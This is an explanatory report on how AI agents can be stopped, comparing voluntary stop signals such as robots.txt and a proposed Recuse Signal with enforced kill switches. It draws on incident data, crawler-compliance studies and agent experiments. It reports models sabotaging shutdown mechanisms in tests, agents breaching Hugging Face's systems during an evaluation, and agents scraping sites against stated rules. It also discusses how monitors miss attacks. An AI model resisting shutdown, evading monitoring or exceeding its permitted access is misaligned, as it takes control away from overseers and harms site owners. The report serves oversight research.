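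The four parties may not need a single ranking. Before Duet makes a payment, its user has to approve it, and a separate automated check still assesses whether the payment matches what the user intended. Stop signals could work similarly, with the user, the operator or the site each able to end work on that site without the others' agreement. This would suit emergencies, where waiting for agreement would delay the stop, but it would also lead to more mistaken and self-interested stops, and someone would have to hear complaints about them.

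In a more moderate version of this position, the agent would report the site's stop signal to its user, who could then decide whether to continue. This depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them, Help Net Security reports. Users of a background agent will also often be away when it asks. The agent must then either wait, which means obeying the site for the time being, or carry on, in which case the damage may be done before they reply.

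## The case that only an enforced stop is a stop

A site's owner, a user and an operator may each have a claim to stop an agent, but a voluntary signal relies on the agent to stop itself. Critics object that such a signal works best on agents that seldom need stopping, because careful operators are the ones who will build agents that look for it. Someone who wants to do damage will leave the check out, and an agent that has gone wrong by accident may misjudge the signal too. Perez gives the fullest version of this argument, drawing on how people learned to stop escalators, chemical plants and trains.

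### Taking the decision away from the agent

A language model only produces text. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request, and a separate program that holds the account's password carries it out. A stop instruction is more text for the model to weigh against its task, and Perez argues that firmer wording doesn't change this. But the program is conventional software. Somebody can revoke its credentials, close its account or cut its connection, and the emails will stop no matter what the model writes.

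Theoretical work on shutdown gives another reason not to rely on an agent to stop itself. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. Punishing disobedience doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that loses 1,000 points for ignoring a halt would still ignore it to finish a task worth 1,001. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, whom Perez cites, proved that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task's reward, so a designer would have to rank the halt above every other goal. Even that works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. The proof concerns idealised agents that maximise a score, which today's language models resemble only loosely.

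An agent can also obey too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants something outside the agent to check who sent a command, confirm the sender's authority and carry out the stop. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it, or to disable the mechanism.

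### Four kinds of stop

Besides asking who may stop a system, what evidence justifies the stop and whose knowledge counts, Perez asks what people can technically interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects. He compares the answers for four technologies:

| Technology | What people can interrupt | Who may do it | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | One machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
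| Process plant | A running process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Readings beyond limits fixed in advance | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also act on it | Signals defined in rulebooks | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | Parts of the system, one at a time | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the regulated company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

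An escalator's stop button doesn't depend on the machine's compliance, so the weak point is that someone nearby has to press it. A man trapped in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 died ten days later, and the transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

Process plants often have an automatic system that closes valves when a sensor reading crosses a limit, without anyone pressing a button. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. Robots.txt only partly has this kind of default, since compliant crawlers stay out of a site if a server error keeps them from reading the file but can crawl it if the file is missing.

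Railways long relied on drivers to obey signals. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if a train stopped on the line, its guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile and placed small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as danger. The charge was a request in that the driver still worked the brakes, but the rules gave him no discretion and he had strong reason to avoid a collision. Later, crews could lay a wire clip across the rails to turn the signals behind them to danger, without anyone else having to make a decision.

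A request can fail even when everyone means well, as passenger alarms on trains show. Pulling the alarm between stations sends a message to the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told them their message had arrived, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed down onto the track.

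Perez argues that agentic AI differs from other machines because it may work against the stop. A train resists stopping only through its momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but managers and engineers devised the scheme. A sufficiently capable agent could work out how people intend to stop it and find a way to prevent them.

### An agent in several places at once

Even a cooperative agent can be hard to stop completely. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene. Suppose an agent is ordering supplies for a company. Its model provider can stop the model from producing new output, but orders already issued may still go through. The company can cut the agent's access to one supplier's site, but the agent's program may retry or switch to another. Someone can shut down the server that runs the program, but the program can start again elsewhere. If the servers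 that run the model stop answering, the program continues with requests already under way. The last two places are the processors and the power supply, and cutting the power may destroy the logs that would show what happened. None of these measures cancels an order a supplier has already accepted, and usually no single party controls all six places.

Companies have started to sell partial solutions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the switch can only block credentials that the customer manages.

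Perez also describes six scenarios in which a stop fails, and several get worse with many agents. In one, a financial agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. In another, an assistant deployed at scale drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a stop by itself. If those steps happen on fifty different sites, each site's owner sees only one or two of them. Any scheme in which independent parties decide when to halt an agent has this problem, whether they ask the agent to stop or block it.

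In a third scenario, an agent diverts electricity to its own computation and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and people may go without water for days.

### How Hugging Face stopped agents it could not identify

In July 2026, Hugging Face enforced a stop on OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company relied largely on its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. The company still did not know which model was responsible when it published the disclosure on 16 July. The agents had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

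OpenAI took four days to trace the agents. On 21 July it named them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's statement that its own security team discovered anomalous activity by the models, while Hugging Face's staff and agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

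The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for enforced stops. Hugging Face didn't need consent from the agents or their operator, and waiting for the operator would have taken days. The incident doesn't show whether a posted stop signal would have stopped any of the agents, because Hugging Face used its own security measures.

However, the stop came after the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and it could protect only Hugging Face's own systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the agents also gained access to at least four publicly available services and targeted a customer of another AI company. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company said that guardrails on American models had hampered its response, so it turned to a Chinese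 model. Safeguards that make a model refuse to help with attacks can also make it refuse to help a defender study one.

OpenAI later said that guardrails it already used in production, but not in the test, would have detected the incident as unsafe. Axios reports that OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so uncertainty leads to a stop, as it did on the old railways. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it is judging the new system against an incident it already understands.

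The incident also led to political support for enforced stops. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu says the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

### What stopped harmful systems in the past

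Hugging Face is one company with a capable security team. To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

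For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did) and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements himself or with rules he had set in advance. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts only stops that interrupted the harm. In 2016, for instance, a security robot collided with a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counts as unstopped.

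Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Another 34 were cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Among the unstopped incidents, someone had an available stop and didn't use it in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. For most kinds of harm, a technical means existed and nobody had the authority to require its use. For physical harm, the technical means was usually missing:

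| Type of harm | Incidents lacking legal or institutional authority | Incidents lacking technical means |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Agentic systems, which in this study include driverless cars and patrol robots, follow the same pattern as physical systems. The technical means to stop them was missing in 30 of 35 incidents, so giving someone the authority to order a stop would often achieve little until somebody built a way to carry it out. Yet people or mechanisms stopped agentic systems more often than non-agentic ones (32% of incidents versus 18%), and Perez can't tell why. Only two incidents in the whole set involved a system that resisted a stop, including a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

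The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear there. The figure is therefore not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail. It does seem robust as a description of the database, since it was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

Other findings depend more on the coding. In 80% of the retained incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, the agreement scores are 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This correction tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, mostly chosen because they were difficult or high-stakes, and changed the coding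 of five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is even weaker. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and under his coding rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms automatically counted as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 incidents coded as lacking authority. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is that such content is hard to screen would classify many of those incidents as technical. The breakdown by autonomy also rests on one of the least reliable classifications in the study.

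The study's 80% figure is less direct evidence for enforcement than it seems. The study has no category for machine-readable requests, so it can't show how often they would have worked. The most common kind of stop was also a company's own decision. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages. Microsoft acted voluntarily, but the shutdown didn't depend on Tay's cooperation. A request to a willing operator can therefore lead to an enforced stop.

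### Where enforcement runs out

Defenders of voluntary signals can reply that enforcement fails too, because an enforcer first has to notice the problem. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. People can also misread a warning. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed control-room alarms to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

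Even people who understand the danger may not act. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time. The 340 incidents in which someone left an available stop unused also support this.

A powerful stop mechanism can become a danger. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch for AI would cause the disaster its supporters fear. The claim is sweeping, but anyone able to trigger such a switch without authority could shut down services that hospitals or banks depend on.

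The strongest reply is that a voluntary signal can reach agents outside an enforcer's control. Once people copy a model's files and run them on their own machines, no provider can withdraw access to the model. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed AI chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. But existing versions would need hardening against tampering, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Until then, a website can block an agent running on a copied model, but it can't stop the agent from visiting the next site. A standard stop signal could reach that agent on every site that posts one. It would work only if the agent's software still checked for signals, which is most plausible when the person running it means no harm.

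That may describe many of the agents that cause trouble. Perez acknowledges that agents in realistic tests more often drift off course than resist shutdown. In one set of benign scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. A drifting agent might well obey a clear instruction to leave.

Requests can also bring together people who can act but whom nobody can command. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers cooperated to contain it. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez takes this as a warning against relying on goodwill. But no single authority covered all those companies, so the practical alternative to asking was to leave some out.

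Perez also plans for stops that fail. He wants physical equipment under an agent's control to have a manual stop that anyone present can use without a password, which would combine the open access of a public signal with enforcement. He would also require a delay before certain actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, for example, or a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable. The delay limits the damage from an agent that ignores a request and gives an enforcer time to find out whose agent it is.

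## Do crawlers obey robots.txt, and do they say who they are?

The arguments for and against voluntary signals both depend on how often automated visitors comply. Robots.txt offers good evidence on this because a website's server log records every visit, including the time, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the user-agent string in which the visitor identifies itself. A researcher can therefore publish a file of rules and count the requests that break them. The log is much weaker evidence of who the visitor was, since visitors supply their own user-agent strings.

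AI companies often change their fetchers and policies, so the 2024 results describe only how the programs behaved at the time. Some have behaved differently since.

### Tests from 2024

Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, describe a May 2024 test that used no server log. They chose five websites, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes, whose robots.txt files excluded ChatGPT-User. For each site they wrote 20 questions about prices or rankings that change daily, and told ChatGPT to consult the site. Its accuracy ranged from 36% to 60%, and they concluded that ChatGPT-User had opened pages it was supposed to avoid.

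Cui and colleagues also tried other assistants on one of the five sites, a shop for security cameras. Perplexity got 56% of the answers right, while the assistants from Cohere and You.com got none. The zeros make lucky guessing an unlikely explanation for Perplexity's score. But a correct answer doesn't show which program fetched the information. An assistant could have found a current price in a search index or on another site, and Cui and colleagues note that some assistants query a search service even when the user supplies a link.

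Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, avoided this problem by building two small websites of their own, with text, images and links. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk group, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their personal pages and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

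Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. (The paper's text says OAI-SearchBot obeyed, but its table lists that crawler as untested.) ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded robots.txt and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. Nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT to visit, and Liu and colleagues confirmed that the visit came from OpenAI but could not explain it.

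Seven out of nine crawlers complying is a good result for a voluntary rule, but the test used two obscure sites whose pages operators had little to gain by taking. The researchers were also watching for 12 other crawlers that never visited, so the test doesn't show how those behave.

In November 2024 the team also asked AI assistants to open the test pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both requested robots.txt first and then did not open the pages it disallowed. Meta's documentation called its fetcher Meta-ExternalFetcher, but the fetcher identified itself as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent, names that Meta also used when it collected training data. Site owners therefore could not have used Meta's crawler names to block training-data collection while still letting its assistant fetch pages for users.

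Other developers' tools were far less likely to obey robots.txt. Some add-ons in ChatGPT's store could open web pages. When a user clicked "Allow", the add-on contacted its developer's server, which fetched the page. Liu and colleagues told each of the 5,000 most popular add-ons to fetch a page from a test site. They grouped the resulting visits by domain and network address and found 23 separate crawlers. One obeyed robots.txt, one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, and one usually skipped the file. The other 20 never requested it.

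Most of these developers probably wrote a short program to fetch pages and didn't think about robots.txt, rather than deciding to ignore it. An agent would also miss a stop signal if its developer had not written code to look for one.

### How a compliance ratio works

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) examines how bots respond as a site tightens its rules, which two small test sites can't show. The researchers used web logs from their own institution, Duke University. Over 40 days, they followed 130 bots that declared a name, along with many anonymous visitors, while publishing progressively stricter versions of robots.txt. They presented the study at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2025.

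They scored bots by compliance ratio, which is the number of requests that keep to a rule divided by all the requests the bot made while the rule applied. Here is how it works for three kinds of rule, with invented numbers:

| Rule for ExampleBot | What ExampleBot does | Compliance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of /archive/ | Makes 50 requests, 5 of them in the archive | 45/50 = 90% |
| Wait 30 seconds between requests | Makes 50 requests, 20 of them too soon | 30/50 = 60% |
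| Stay out of the whole site | Requests robots.txt once and other pages nine times | 1/10 = 10% |

In the last row, only the request for robots.txt itself conforms. The rule about waiting is an older extension that some sites still use, although RFC 9309 doesn't include it.

Kim and colleagues found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. This is discouraging for stop signals, because an order to withdraw completely is about as strict as a rule can be. They also found that some categories of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

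Yet some categories had high compliance ratios even though their bots seldom fetched robots.txt. A bot can comply with a rule it has never read. If nothing on a site links to /archive/, a crawler that follows links will stay out of it whether or not robots.txt mentions it. A bot that visits once an hour will always satisfy a request to wait 30 seconds between visits. A high ratio is therefore evidence of obedience only if it rose when the rule appeared. If 44 of ExampleBot's 50 requests avoided the archive before the owner disallowed it, 45 out of 50 afterwards is very little evidence that the bot obeyed the rule.

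A crawler may also seldom fetch robots.txt for an innocent reason. Its operator can download the file once, perhaps under a different crawler's name, and share the copy among many machines. But the standard's guideline is to use a copy for no more than 24 hours, so a site that a crawler visited every day for 40 days should have received about 40 requests for the file, under one name or another.

Pooling the requests of many bots distorts the compliance ratio in a different way. Suppose ten bots visit a site whose robots.txt disallows all crawling. Nine request robots.txt and leave, and the tenth skips it and fetches 991 pages. The pooled compliance ratio is under 1%, because only 9 of the 1,000 requests were compliant, even though nine of the ten bots obeyed. An owner worried about server load should look at the requests. Someone trying to stop a group of agents would want to know how many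 of them left and how much harm the remaining one could do.

### Conflicting results for ChatGPT-User

Researchers and companies have checked ChatGPT-User several times, with conflicting results:

| Date | Source | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Liu and colleagues | Requested robots.txt and stayed out |
| March 2025 | Cui and colleagues | Requested robots.txt, then opened a closed page |
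| August 2025 | Cloudflare | Requested robots.txt and stayed out |
| First half of 2026 | TollBit, as reported by PPC Land | Opened closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it |

In the March 2025 test, Cui and colleagues set up a server whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User to visit everything except one directory. They then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. According to the server log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and that page within the same second. OpenAI had not yet announced its robots.txt exemption for ChatGPT-User.

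This contradicts the result from four months earlier, possibly because OpenAI changed the program in between. Liu and colleagues had closed their entire sites, while Cui and colleagues closed only one directory, so a fault in how the program compared paths would have shown up only in the later test. The program may also have sent both requests together, without waiting to read the rules. The log records only one visit, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

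The latest figures come from TollBit, which licenses publishers' content to AI companies and monitors bots. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot did so most widely, each opening closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them.

TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy is. This definition is clear and suits an owner who only wants to know whether anyone ignored the file. But it includes fetches for users, which OpenAI treats as possibly exempt, and presumably visits by crawlers still using yesterday's copy of the file. TollBit also has a commercial interest in the result, because publishers who lose faith in robots.txt have more reason to pay for monitoring and licensing.

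TollBit's "nearly half" figure counts sites, so it doesn't show how often a fetcher obeys robots.txt. If a fetcher opened a closed page on only 1% of its visits and visited each site 70 times, it would break the rules at least once on about half of the sites (1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.51). A fetcher that ignored robots.txt altogether could produce a similar figure if it requested no closed pages on half of the sites.

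Low violation counts for other fetchers are just as hard to interpret, because a fetcher can't violate robots.txt on a site that doesn't disallow it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points out that a newer agent may have a clean record simply because few site owners have heard of it.

Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt* reports a small test of twelve assistants. Testers pasted links into each assistant by hand, including one to a page that robots.txt disallowed. That page contained a canary, a piece of text planted so that the testers would recognise it in an answer. Nine assistants fetched the page, and most of them repeated the canary. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch it.

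The test used one site and one round of questions, and Search Engine World calls the result a snapshot. Still, it is odd that Perplexity's assistant obeyed robots.txt, since the company claims an exemption for it. A program with a written exemption evidently doesn't always use it. In March 2025, by contrast, ChatGPT-User broke a rule that it was supposed to follow according to OpenAI's documentation.

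### The dispute over Perplexity's visitors

All these tests can be used to identify a crawler only if it gives its own name or comes from a known network address. Perplexity's critics accused it of sending crawlers that did neither.

The accusation dates from 2024, when Wired found that Perplexity could reconstruct one of the magazine's articles even though Wired's robots.txt barred the company. According to Press Gazette's *Third party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*, Perplexity later amended its policies to say that it respects robots.txt and employs only outside companies that do the same. That promise is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's claim that fetches requested by users are exempt from robots.txt, unless the promise covers only the company's ordinary crawling.

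In August 2025, Corral and colleagues at Cloudflare published a more controlled test. They registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and disallowed all bots in robots.txt. When they asked Perplexity about these sites, it gave detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare reported visits under Perplexity's declared names, as well as traffic that presented itself as an ordinary browser. In the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then made no further requests.

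Cloudflare attributed three to six million undeclared requests a day to Perplexity. Perplexity replied that this was someone else's traffic. It said the requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and that it used the service only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling.

The first part of the reply may well be right about the daily total. If many companies rent browsers from the same service, their requests will look alike in a log. It explains the test on the new domains less well, because hardly anyone except Cloudflare's staff knew those sites existed. Someone fetched the pages so that Perplexity could answer, and if BrowserBase fetched them, Perplexity was presumably the customer.

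The argument about users could justify ignoring robots.txt, but it doesn't explain why the visitor left out Perplexity's name when the company already had a declared name for such fetches, Perplexity-User. A browser running in the cloud is still a browser, so its user-agent string may describe the software accurately without mentioning who is using it. But a site owner trying to address one company's agents still can't identify them from that string.

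Cloudflare also has an interest in this dispute, because it sells protection against bots. But others can easily repeat its test on the new domains, and the comparison with ChatGPT makes the result more convincing. The test shows that Perplexity obtained pages their owner had closed to bots, at least in the summer of 2025. It doesn't measure how often this happened on other sites.

### What server logs miss

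Logs list visitors under the names they give, so false names can make a compliance ratio too high or too low. Suppose a site closes its archive to ExampleBot, and the log shows 100 requests under that name, 10 of them for archive pages. ExampleBot's compliance ratio is 90%. But if an impostor sent those 10 requests, the real ExampleBot obeyed every time, and its operator is blamed for the impostor's requests.

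Now suppose that all 100 requests under ExampleBot's name follow the rules, but its operator also sends the archive 50 rule-breaking requests under the name of an ordinary browser. ExampleBot's compliance rate in the log is 100%, although only 100 of its operator's 150 requests, or about 67%, complied. An operator can therefore improve its measured record by disguising the requests that break the rules.

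Network addresses help researchers catch impostors. If a company publishes the addresses its crawler uses, researchers can discard visits made under the crawler's name from other addresses. But Liu and colleagues found published addresses for only 9 of 21 AI crawlers. For the rest, they searched the internet for reports of the same crawler at the same or neighbouring addresses. Kim and colleagues also looked for impostors in their logs. Neither kind of check finds an operator that leaves out its name and rents machines from someone else.

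Some bots give a true name that doesn't help site owners. When Cui and colleagues used Gemini's Deep Research feature, which reads many web pages to write a report, a bot visited their server under the name "Google". Google's documentation lists no crawler by that name, so a site owner relying on it could not have known to write a rule for the bot.

Mistakes in a robots.txt file can make a compliant crawler appear to break the rules. Liu and colleagues found errors in the files of about 1% of the sites they studied, such as paths without the opening slash. They also found that an earlier study had overlooked many "Disallow" lines because its software grouped the rules incorrectly. Researchers who test their own websites can check their files by hand, but a company that monitors thousands of customers' sites has to rely on software.

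Instead of relying on logs, researchers can examine what an AI model has learned. Cui and colleagues took sentences from sites that closed themselves to AI crawlers and asked several models to produce the next sentence of the original article. They scored each answer's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical, and counted scores of at least 0.83 as signs that the model had memorised the text. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro reached that level for 112 of 1,796 sentences, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 95 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for 65.

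These numbers are weak evidence of whether crawlers broke the rules. For the commercial models, the prompt included words from the correct sentence and an instruction to use them, which made a close match much easier. The sentences also dated from before 10 May 2023, while the researchers took their list of websites from April 2024, so a crawler could have collected many of the articles before their publishers wrote any rule against it. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that the text could have reached the models through a licensing deal or a company that resells web data.

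### How the evidence differs by operator

Compliance is best among crawlers that large companies run under their own names to collect training data, with Bytespider as the main exception. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* claims that AI scrapers and data providers follow robots.txt 97.8% of the time. Known Agents offers robots.txt tools and displays the figure next to a warning that most publishers' files cover too few bots, so its interest is opposite to TollBit's. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because TollBit's 15% covers programs that fetch pages for users, while Known Agents' figure covers data collectors.

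| Operator or program | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Large companies' training crawlers | Most obey when they use their own names; Bytespider did not |
| AI search crawlers | Three obeyed on two test sites, but the category rarely checked robots.txt in Duke's logs |
| Large companies' assistants | Behaviour varies by company and has changed within months |
| Small developers' add-ons | In 2024, 20 of 23 never requested the file |
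| Scrapers that hide their identity | Some ignore the file, but nobody can calculate a rate |

The conflicting findings on AI search crawlers may come from how researchers group bots. Liu and colleagues counted Amazonbot, Applebot and OAI-SearchBot in this category, all from large companies with reputations to protect. A category that also included smaller operators could easily have a worse average, and that average would be a poor guide to any one crawler.

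Scrapers that hide their identity matter more than their place at the bottom of a table suggests, because AI companies can buy the pages they collect. A company can do this even if its own crawler always obeys robots.txt and identifies itself. Press Gazette reports that experts at major British newspaper publishers, speaking off the record, described third-party scrapers as a growing problem. In its own tests, it used third-party crawler software to get into paywalled news sites, including the Financial Times.

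AI companies can also get content through an intermediary that obeys robots.txt. Common Crawl collects web pages that others use to train models, and its crawler, CCBot, obeyed robots.txt in the test by Liu and colleagues. But Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own bot conflicted with its rules for CCBot. In FineWeb, a training dataset built from Common Crawl's pages, they also found 197,151 pages from 75 websites whose written policies forbid AI training. Many owners had stated their wishes in a policy meant for people but had not named all the relevant crawlers in robots.txt, so CCBot could have followed every rule it was given and still supplied pages they didn't want used for training.

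## Do language-model agents stop when told to?

A crawler's code determines how it responds to robots.txt. If the developer wrote a working check, the crawler skips disallowed paths every time. Without that check, the file has no effect, however it is worded. An AI agent has no such fixed rule, and whether it stops depends on how its language model balances the stop message against its task. Two agents with the same software can respond differently if they run on different models. The same agent can also stop in one run and continue in the next, because model output is partly random.

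To find out whether agents stop, researchers have to show them a stop message many times and count how often they do. In stylised tests, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Perez notes, however, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often such sabotage happens in real use.

### What the Recuse Signal contains

In the Recuse Signal, Munirathinam's proposed standard, each message is a single line that software can recognise, followed by a notice in ordinary language. The line starts with a fixed marker and a version number. A directive comes next, then optional fields:

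| Part of the signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "deny" | Withdraw before starting |
| "throttle" | Proceed, but slowly |
| "warn" | Acknowledge the notice, then proceed |
| "halt" | Stop work that is already under way |
| Scope | Which automated visitors the signal covers |
| Reason | For example, a change freeze, an exceeded budget or a suspected compromise |
| ID | A unique label, so that the server's records can be matched with the agent's report |
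| Expiry | When the signal lapses |

Other fields can give a contact and a link to the full policy. An agent treats an unknown directive as "deny", as it does any unreadable signal, but it ignores unknown fields. Later versions can therefore add fields without blocking older agents.

A server can send the signal with little or no change to its software. Munirathinam built tools that add it to remote logins, database connections and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The Kubernetes tool sends the signal only when an agent tries to change something or open a connection, so an agent that only reads never receives it. Munirathinam confirmed that the signal arrived through all three tools, but tested agents' reactions only on remote logins. Even there, an agent that sends a single command without opening an interactive session may never display the login banner.

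### Turning back at login

In the first of four experiments, Munirathinam gave agents working credentials for a server and asked them how much disk space was free. The task was harmless, so the "deny" signal in the login banner was the only reason to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five trials, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its trials. When Munirathinam hid the banner, the two OpenAI models completed the task every time, which is good evidence that the signal caused them to withdraw.

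A larger experiment used the same kind of task with five models and 20 trials for each directive. The results for "deny" varied widely:

| Model | Withdrew on "deny" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 trials in which it saw the signal |

In most of its trials, Llama produced garbled output and never connected, so its result is weak evidence of whether it obeys stop signals. The other four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, or 82.5%. That average weights the four models equally, but the agents visiting a real server are unlikely to be so evenly split. If nine in ten of a server's agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the rest on Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 60% would withdraw. The samples are also small, so even 20 withdrawals in 20 trials are statistically compatible with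 a true withdrawal rate as low as 83%.

The agents could tell the directives apart. They saw "throttle" or "warn" in 176 trials and never withdrew. But they didn't follow these milder directives. Under "throttle" they sent about as many commands as with no signal, although checking disk space often takes only one command, which leaves little to slow down. Under "warn" they should have mentioned the notice before carrying on, but none did in 100 trials. A server's owner therefore can't rely on an agent to pass a warning on to a person.

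Munirathinam also tested agents whose instructions claimed that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. If the owner really had given permission, GPT-4o was right and the others refused legitimate work. But anyone can write such a claim into a prompt. Claude Code treated the server's own banner as better evidence of the owner's wishes, which would make it harder to get the agent to ignore a stop signal by falsely claiming permission.

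These models date mostly from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence on access for newer models comes from ordinary websites. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents built on six models to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibited scraping in their terms of service, their robots.txt or both. When the prompt didn't mention any rules, five of the models complied with almost none of the prohibitions, and Grok 4.2 complied with 11%.

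Many agents read the rules and scraped the page anyway. When the prompt included links to robots.txt and the terms of service, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but it refrained from scraping only 14% of the sites. The agents' most common explanation was that robots.txt allowed scraping, and they then disregarded the terms.

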